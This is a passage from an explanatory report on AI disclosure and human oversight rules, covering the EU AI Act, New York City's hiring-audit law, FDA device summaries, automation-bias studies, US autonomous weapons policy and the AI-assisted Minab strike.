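The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. The high-risk rules should produce five kinds of information relevant to her case once they start.

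| Information | Who produces it | Who can see it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The developer | Regulators, on request | How the developer built and tested the software, and how accurate it is for different groups |
| Instructions for use | The developer | The employer | The software's purpose, accuracy and known weaknesses, such as its treatment of career gaps |
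| Logs | The software, automatically | The employer, which must keep them for at least six months, and regulators | When the software processed her CV and what it produced |
| Notice | The employer | The applicant | That the employer uses a high-risk AI system to help decide about her |
| Explanation | The employer, if she asks | The applicant | What part the software played and the main elements of the decision |

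The applicant receives only the notice and the explanation. One sentence in the job advertisement would probably be enough for the notice, which is separate from the content labels that Article 50 requires. She has a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing the chance of a job would probably qualify.

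She would learn from a useful explanation that the software marked her down for the three-year gap and that nobody read her application. She could then complain that the scoring disadvantages carers, most of whom are women. An employer might instead write that it "considered several factors, including an automated analysis", which would give her almost no information. The Act calls for "clear and meaningful" explanations but doesn't specify how detailed they must be or oblige the employer to reconsider her.

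The applicant in Lyon already has some rights under European data protection law, but mainly if software alone made the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman refused a cheap mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had affected the result. A mathematical formula was not enough. The Lyon applicant could argue that the software effectively rejected her because nobody read her CV. Her case would be weaker if the recruiter had glanced at it.

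Public bodies have to do more. If the employer were the city council, it would have to assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment would describe how and how often the council will use the software, which groups it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the council will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The council would have to send the results to the regulator and register its use of the software in a public EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Police and migration authorities register in a section of the database that the public can't see.

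A developer can avoid most of these duties if its system is on the high-risk list but poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring CVs almost certainly counts as profiling. A developer that uses the exemption must register the system and write down its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. The European Union's 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, so an employer or a journalist can still find out that a developer considers itself exempt.

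### Sixteen more months

The amendment delays the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties described above. The right to an explanation is in a later chapter, but it depends on those classification rules, so the applicant probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

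In the amendment, the European Union attributes the delay mainly to the lateness of technical standards and of the national bodies meant to supervise the rules. A standard turns a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into tests a developer can carry out. Regulators presume that a developer who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, recounts the delays. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They did not publish the first standard, on how developers manage quality, until October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

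Supporters of the delay argue that companies need the standards before the duties start. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as one reason for the delay. Without standards, a small developer would have to guess which tests a regulator will accept, and might have to redo its testing when the standards appear.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed the problem, with changes that are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027. People affected by these systems could instead object to the delay itself, since an applicant rejected before then gets no notice under the high-risk rules.

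The missing standards are a good reason to postpone the technical duties, because a developer may need a standard to decide how to measure accuracy for different groups. But an employer doesn't need a standard to tell an applicant that software scored her CV, so lawmakers could have kept the original date for the notice alone.

The delay in setting up national regulators may matter more to her. The amendment gives the EU's AI Office more power over systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, but national authorities will still supervise most employers. If France's authority has too few inspectors in December 2027, the employer in Lyon may be no more likely to comply than it is now.

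### New York's bias audit

New York City has required disclosure about hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

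The audit compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the tool lets through. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 of the men and 81 of the women:

selection rate for men = 120 ÷ 400 = 30%

selection rate for women = 81 ÷ 300 = 27%

impact ratio for women = 27% ÷ 30% = 0.9

The ratio is each group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of choosing candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

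American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule. They treat a lower ratio as a sign that a selection method may be discriminating and needs a closer look. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can comply, though it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

A ratio of 0.9 looks reassuring, but many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much difference this could make. If x applicants are missing from the figures and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

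selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x).

Suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 81 ÷ 400, or about 20%, and the ratio would fall to 0.68. If the tool instead advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.51. The published ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with serious discrimination against women or in their favour.

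These are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. They collected the 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where they could calculate the range, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed among the groups in the same way as the other applicants.

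Auditors are allowed to use invented test data when there are too few real applications, and 16% of the audit reports did so. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Applicants can't tell from such an audit whether the employer's use of the software is fair to people like them.

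### Why silence proves nothing

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%), and only 11 employers had published both. They searched in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, and looked mainly at employers that hire Cornell graduates. They couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

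By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though the law would not cover all such software.

The Cornell study can't show how many of the 95% of employers without a visible audit report broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where nobody would find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation because they don't know whether the employer had to publish one.

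If 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 18 reports would mean that 90% of those employers complied. If 300 used one, it would mean that 6% complied.

The city's definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and experience 35% is covered, but one that uses the same software and reverses those weights probably isn't. Applicants can't tell the two employers apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

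Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. One continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In the Cornell study, only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

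Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%. But it does mean that some employers publish unflattering results.

At least one company told the Cornell researchers that, because of the law, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That may protect New Yorkers from a biased tool, or it may leave them with biased human recruiters whom nobody audits.

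### An inspector who waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But someone who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and the city received very few complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective.

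The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

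The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 companies came from lists of employers already known to have published an audit, so even the department's own checks missed employers that had not published one, which are the most likely to be ignoring the law.

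Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complain or to look for violations beyond those in complaints, and it didn't commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

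Those refusals may not last. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026. Levine has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are one of his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. With more analysts, the department could start with employers that advertise many jobs in the city but have published no audit, and ask what software they use.

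### Other states choose notice over audits

Other American states are copying New York's notice to candidates more readily than its audit. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). From October 2027, Connecticut will require a more detailed notice that covers the tool's name and purpose, the personal data it uses and the source of that data. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to make employers also give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision.

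Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, covering jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and other important decisions. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess each system's effects. After objections from industry, legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the compulsory assessments, but still entitles people to notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review.

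An individual explanation is more useful to the applicant with the career gap, because she can use it to dispute a wrong fact or an unfair criterion. But only a comparison of many cases can reveal a general pattern, as with the hospital's older patients. New York requires such a comparison for sex and race, although employers often do it badly. Colorado's original assessments might have required one for more groups.

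Europe's data protection law also makes such comparisons harder, because it restricts the use of sensitive data such as race. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets more developers and deployers use this data to detect and correct bias, if it is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. This helps only if the employer has the data. An employer that relies on applicants to volunteer their race could have the same gaps as the audits in New York.

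### Medical devices and clinicians

In medicine, it is usually easier to tell whether a rule applies. A company can't legally sell a medical device that needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until the FDA grants it, and the FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises. Researchers therefore know which devices should have a summary and can check what it contains.

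*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, scored summaries of 1,012 devices out of 17, giving points for information such as the source of the training data, the people in the test data and the device's accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. After the FDA published voluntary principles for AI devices in 2021, the average rose by less than one point.

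The FDA sees much more than it publishes, so a low score doesn't mean a device is unsafe or nobody checked it. But a hospital choosing between two programs that look for strokes on brain scans may not learn from the summaries how often either one misses a stroke, or whether the developer tested it on patients like the hospital's own.

Clinicians may get more information from their software supplier. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users access to 31 pieces of information about the predictive tools they supply. These include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, and how its developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on developers.

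A separate law from 2016 encourages developers to explain individual recommendations. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice. For example, a program that recommends a lower dose of a drug could show the patient's kidney test and the guideline it applied. Most of the other disclosure duties offer developers no such benefit. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

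Even where such information exists, it may not reach the person who needs it. A nurse working from a ranked list of patients doesn't have time to read 31 entries between patients.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One of the best-known failures of automated decisions in public services involved the Dutch tax authority. From 2013, it used a model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) found in *Xenophobic Machines* that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials checking an application weren't told why it had scored highly.

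Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud or had to repay benefits over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Many owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Some parents who asked for their files received almost entirely blacked-out pages. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

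Software was only part of the cause. The tax authority interpreted the law so harshly that a family could lose its whole benefit for the year over a small error, and the courts accepted this for years. A perfectly fair model would still have led to this treatment, but for a different set of families.

Disclosure could still have exposed one of the wrongs earlier. A public list of the model's inputs would have shown any journalist or lawyer who looked that it used nationality, whereas a notice that software had helped select her application wouldn't have told a mother that her nationality had counted against her. The EU Act classifies systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so a model like this one will need a fundamental-rights assessment and an entry in the EU database from December 2027.

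### Registers with missing entries

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, but these tend to be incomplete. The Netherlands started a national register in 2022, partly because of the scandal. For *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using. They reported 433 systems and hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of them. Publication was still largely voluntary, and only 5% of the systems were in the register.

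A compulsory register can also stay nearly empty. In February 2024 the British government told its central departments to publish records of the algorithms that affect the public. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The requirement was government policy rather than a statute, and departments that ignored it faced no penalty.

New York City's Local Law 35 requires an annual list of the algorithmic tools city agencies use. In a 2026 follow-up to an earlier audit, the State Comptroller found that the city had made progress but still had no complete inventory (City & State, 2026). Agencies decide for themselves what to report. The city replied that its March list contained a record number of tools (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). The list can be longer than ever and still incomplete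 if agencies adopt tools faster than they report them.

The Dutch auditors could estimate how much was missing because they asked organisations directly what they used instead of relying on the register. The organisations may still have left some systems out, so 5% could be too high. Purchasing records would be another check, at least for software an agency bought separately.

### Which designs do organisations obey?

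None of these cases shows an AI disclosure duty that organisations widely obeyed and that gave people the information they needed. Compliance is highest under the FDA's rules. Developers know whether they need authorisation, a named regulator decides whether to grant it, and they can't sell a device without it, so most authorised devices have a public summary. But the FDA has required so little information in the summaries that many are nearly useless to a hospital.

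New York City made the opposite mistake by specifying the calculation that employers must publish, including which groups to compare, but letting employers decide whether they had to publish it. The inspector then waited for complaints, although the people affected had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain.

A city could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses software to score or filter applicants, regardless of how much weight it gives the result. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and an inspector could expose a false "no" by asking to see the recruiter's screen. Employers that use no such software would have to fill in a one-line form. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send their audits to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep old versions. Some employers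 in New York had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

The EU Act includes parts of this design, since developers have to register even when they claim an exemption. Its weak point is that private employers don't have to register their use of high-risk systems. If an employer never sends the notice, the applicant in Lyon won't know she can ask for an explanation. A French inspector could find such employers by getting a customer list from each registered developer of hiring software and asking each customer for a copy of its notice.

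## Does human oversight put someone responsible in charge?

Telling the applicant in Lyon that software scored her CV doesn't correct a bad score. The EU AI Act relies on human oversight to do that, which means a person supervises the system while it works and can overrule it. Supporters hope that this person will catch errors before they hurt anyone, and that someone will be responsible for each decision. But the supervising employee can be held responsible for an error they had no real chance of catching.

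### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act first requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This duty follows the same delayed timetable as the other high-risk rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Bauer Group's company compliance notes, *Human Oversight*, add that overseers can disregard or reverse an output and can stop the system. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the deployer has to choose people with the competence, training and authority for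 the job.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves much open about human oversight. For example, it sets no minimum time for each check, and a nurse who checks a model's rankings of 400 patients in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each. She may know that the model misjudges older patients, but she can't spot a particular mistake if her screen shows only the ranking and not the referral letter. And if she has to write a justification each time she overrules the model but not when she accepts its ranking, the extra work discourages her from using her authority to overrule it.

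An inspector could easily check whether the software has an override button and whether the nurse attended a training course, but would find it much harder to check whether she would notice a wrong ranking at four in the afternoon. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with this requirement. An inspector could instead slip known errors into the nurse's list and count how many she catches, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

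### The responsibility gap

Even a well-designed check will miss some errors, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame for those. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people have traditionally held the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they could predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Blaming them for that behavior would be unfair, so society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

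The argument assumes that people are morally responsible only for what they can foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says the responsibility gap is growing because people have less direct control over more complex technology, which makes it less reasonable to hold them responsible for it. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies shouldn't use weapons that choose their own targets.

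The usual reply is that nobody has to deploy an unpredictable machine. The hospital's managers can predict that the model will misjudge some patients, even if they can't predict which ones. If they use it anyway, they have chosen to expose patients to that risk, and they can be asked why they thought it acceptable, what tests they ran and what they did to limit the damage. Ignorance is a poor excuse when they could have run the model on last year's patients and compared its rankings with how those patients fared.

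This reply seems right to me for most systems now in use, but it doesn't remove the gap completely. Suppose the managers tested the model thoroughly, found that it made fewer mistakes than the doctors it replaced, and checked its results every month. Then the model makes a kind of error nobody had seen before, and a patient dies. The managers still have to explain their decision to use the model, but if the explanation is good, they don't deserve blame for the death. Similarly, a careful doctor who makes a reasonable decision may not deserve blame if the patient dies. The patient's family may still be owed compensation, which the law can provide without finding anyone to blame.

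### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame someone, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which is built to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human is blamed, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

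One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots had to take over in a confusing emergency. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the automation returned control to them when flying was hardest.

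The same problem arose with a self-driving car on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

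Vasquez repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip, and looked up about a second before the crash. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two to one, and its managers rarely watched the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

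In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it. An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber could have foreseen that someone sitting alone in a car that nearly always drove itself would stop paying attention, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A company that can meet its safety duties by having a tired employee watch a screen has less reason to fix the software.

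### How often do people catch the errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies describe. They follow bad advice, and they overrule good advice, sometimes in ways that increase discrimination.

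Green's second objection is that oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it shouldn't use at all. An official who doubts an algorithm's accuracy may accept it if a caseworker will review each result. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say before the system starts. This would move the burden from the caseworker to the agency, much as the reply to Matthias does.

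Experiments in medicine show how strong automation bias can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

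| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a clinic than in the experiment. A product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40 would be unlikely to stay in use, and a rating one step off on the scale doesn't always mean a missed cancer. But rarer errors could be harder to catch, because a radiologist who has agreed with the software 500 times in a row has little reason to doubt it the next time.

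Similar results have appeared with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained no deliberate errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. It is discouraging for Article 14, which expects overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, that doctors with this training still made more mistakes when the advice was flawed.

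Access to a model can still help a great deal. In another trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 58 trained doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Those with access averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit. In its trial of 92 doctors, using the model raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

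Qazi's first trial tested what happens when the model's advice is wrong, while the other two tested whether advice of ordinary quality helps on balance. A doctor can benefit from a model overall and still follow its wrong advice. In both trials that found a benefit, the model alone did at least about as well as the doctors using it, so these trials are better evidence that models help doctors than that doctors supervise models effectively. All three trials used written cases and models that are now old.

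### When a second look helps

A simple calculation shows why adding a person can make a system better or worse. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Together they get the right answer in this share of cases:

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers. The combined accuracy is 90.5%, only half a percentage point better than the AI alone. If a better AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects and spoils answers at the same rates, the combined accuracy is 92.75%, which is worse than the AI alone.

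*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. The combination tended to do better when people were the stronger of the two, probably because they could tell when to trust the AI. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy by making a few routine answers worse may still be worth having if she also stops the rare error that would kill someone.

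The best evidence that combining human judgment with AI can work comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while two radiologists working without AI detected 73.8% and raised no fewer false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

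The Swedish radiologists used AI differently from those in the mammography experiment. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores, so scans got a second opinion where it was most useful. The radiologists could judge the image for themselves instead of approving a score, and they had more time for difficult scans because they spent less on low-risk ones. The software was also a working product with no deliberate errors.

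The trial tested radiologists and software working together, including any automation bias, and followed real patients long enough to reveal missed cancers. A hospital considering an AI system could ask for this kind of evidence instead of assuming that a qualified doctor will catch the system's errors. But the trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show how many errors the radiologists prevented.

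### The American rule on autonomous weapons

Nobody can run a trial like this in a war, where the people an error might harm can't consent and the military controls most of the evidence. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 gives no protection there.

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them, including weapons that an operator can override (DefenseScoop, 2023). It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

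The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapons pass realistic tests. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

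Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't explain what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The level could reasonably differ between a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where a person may have only seconds to act, and a drone searching for vehicles in a town. But without criteria, it is hard to show that a commander has broken the rule. The directive also doesn't bind the CIA or law enforcement, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out.

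A Pentagon official recently described the directive as stricter than it is. The official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. But the directive's definition allows a weapon to choose and attack targets after a person has switched it on. The operator may then be making her judgment hours before the attack, when she knows less about who will be there.

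The directive's treatment of software leaves a larger gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile, although the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them now makes some of the most important decisions. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved doesn't select its own target. The program that suggested those coordinates may have had far more influence on who dies, but it isn't usually counted as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Even this would leave out a program that only recommends targets for an officer to approve, however quickly she has to decide.

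The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been made public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but it also prevents a developer from cutting off a military customer for misuse, as it could cut off the fraudster.

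The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require ways for operators to monitor and stop these systems, and records of how the systems selected targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

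### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead (summarised in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026).

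NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped the American military organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to check each target, because many teams could have worked at the same time and some may have prepared their targets long before the war. To judge whether the checks were real, an outsider would need to know how long each reviewer spent and what information she had.

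Bloomberg reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. Its account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, based on officials involved, lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline goes further, saying that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike. The headline of *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* also goes further, calling Palantir's AI the origin of the strike, although the article's summary lists AI as one of several causes.

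Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

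Several of these statements could be true at once. Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and still recommended the school because the data it received were old. An officer could have made the final decision and still had no way to see the mistake, if every source on her screen described the site as a military facility. Or someone may have ignored warning signs. Depending on what happened, responsibility could lie with the people who maintained the data, designed the review or cut the staff, or with the officer who approved the strike, and nobody outside the inquiry can tell which without the findings.

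Human approval of the Minab strike therefore does little to establish who was responsible for it. If the Pentagon punished only the officer who approved the strike, she could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the people who gave her bad data and too little time. Blaming only Maven would protect both them and the officer.

US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike at the time. More AI checking could help if it compares a proposed target with newer images or independent sources, but a second program that reads the same outdated records would probably approve the same school as a target.

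## Who is liable when AI causes harm or helps someone cause it?

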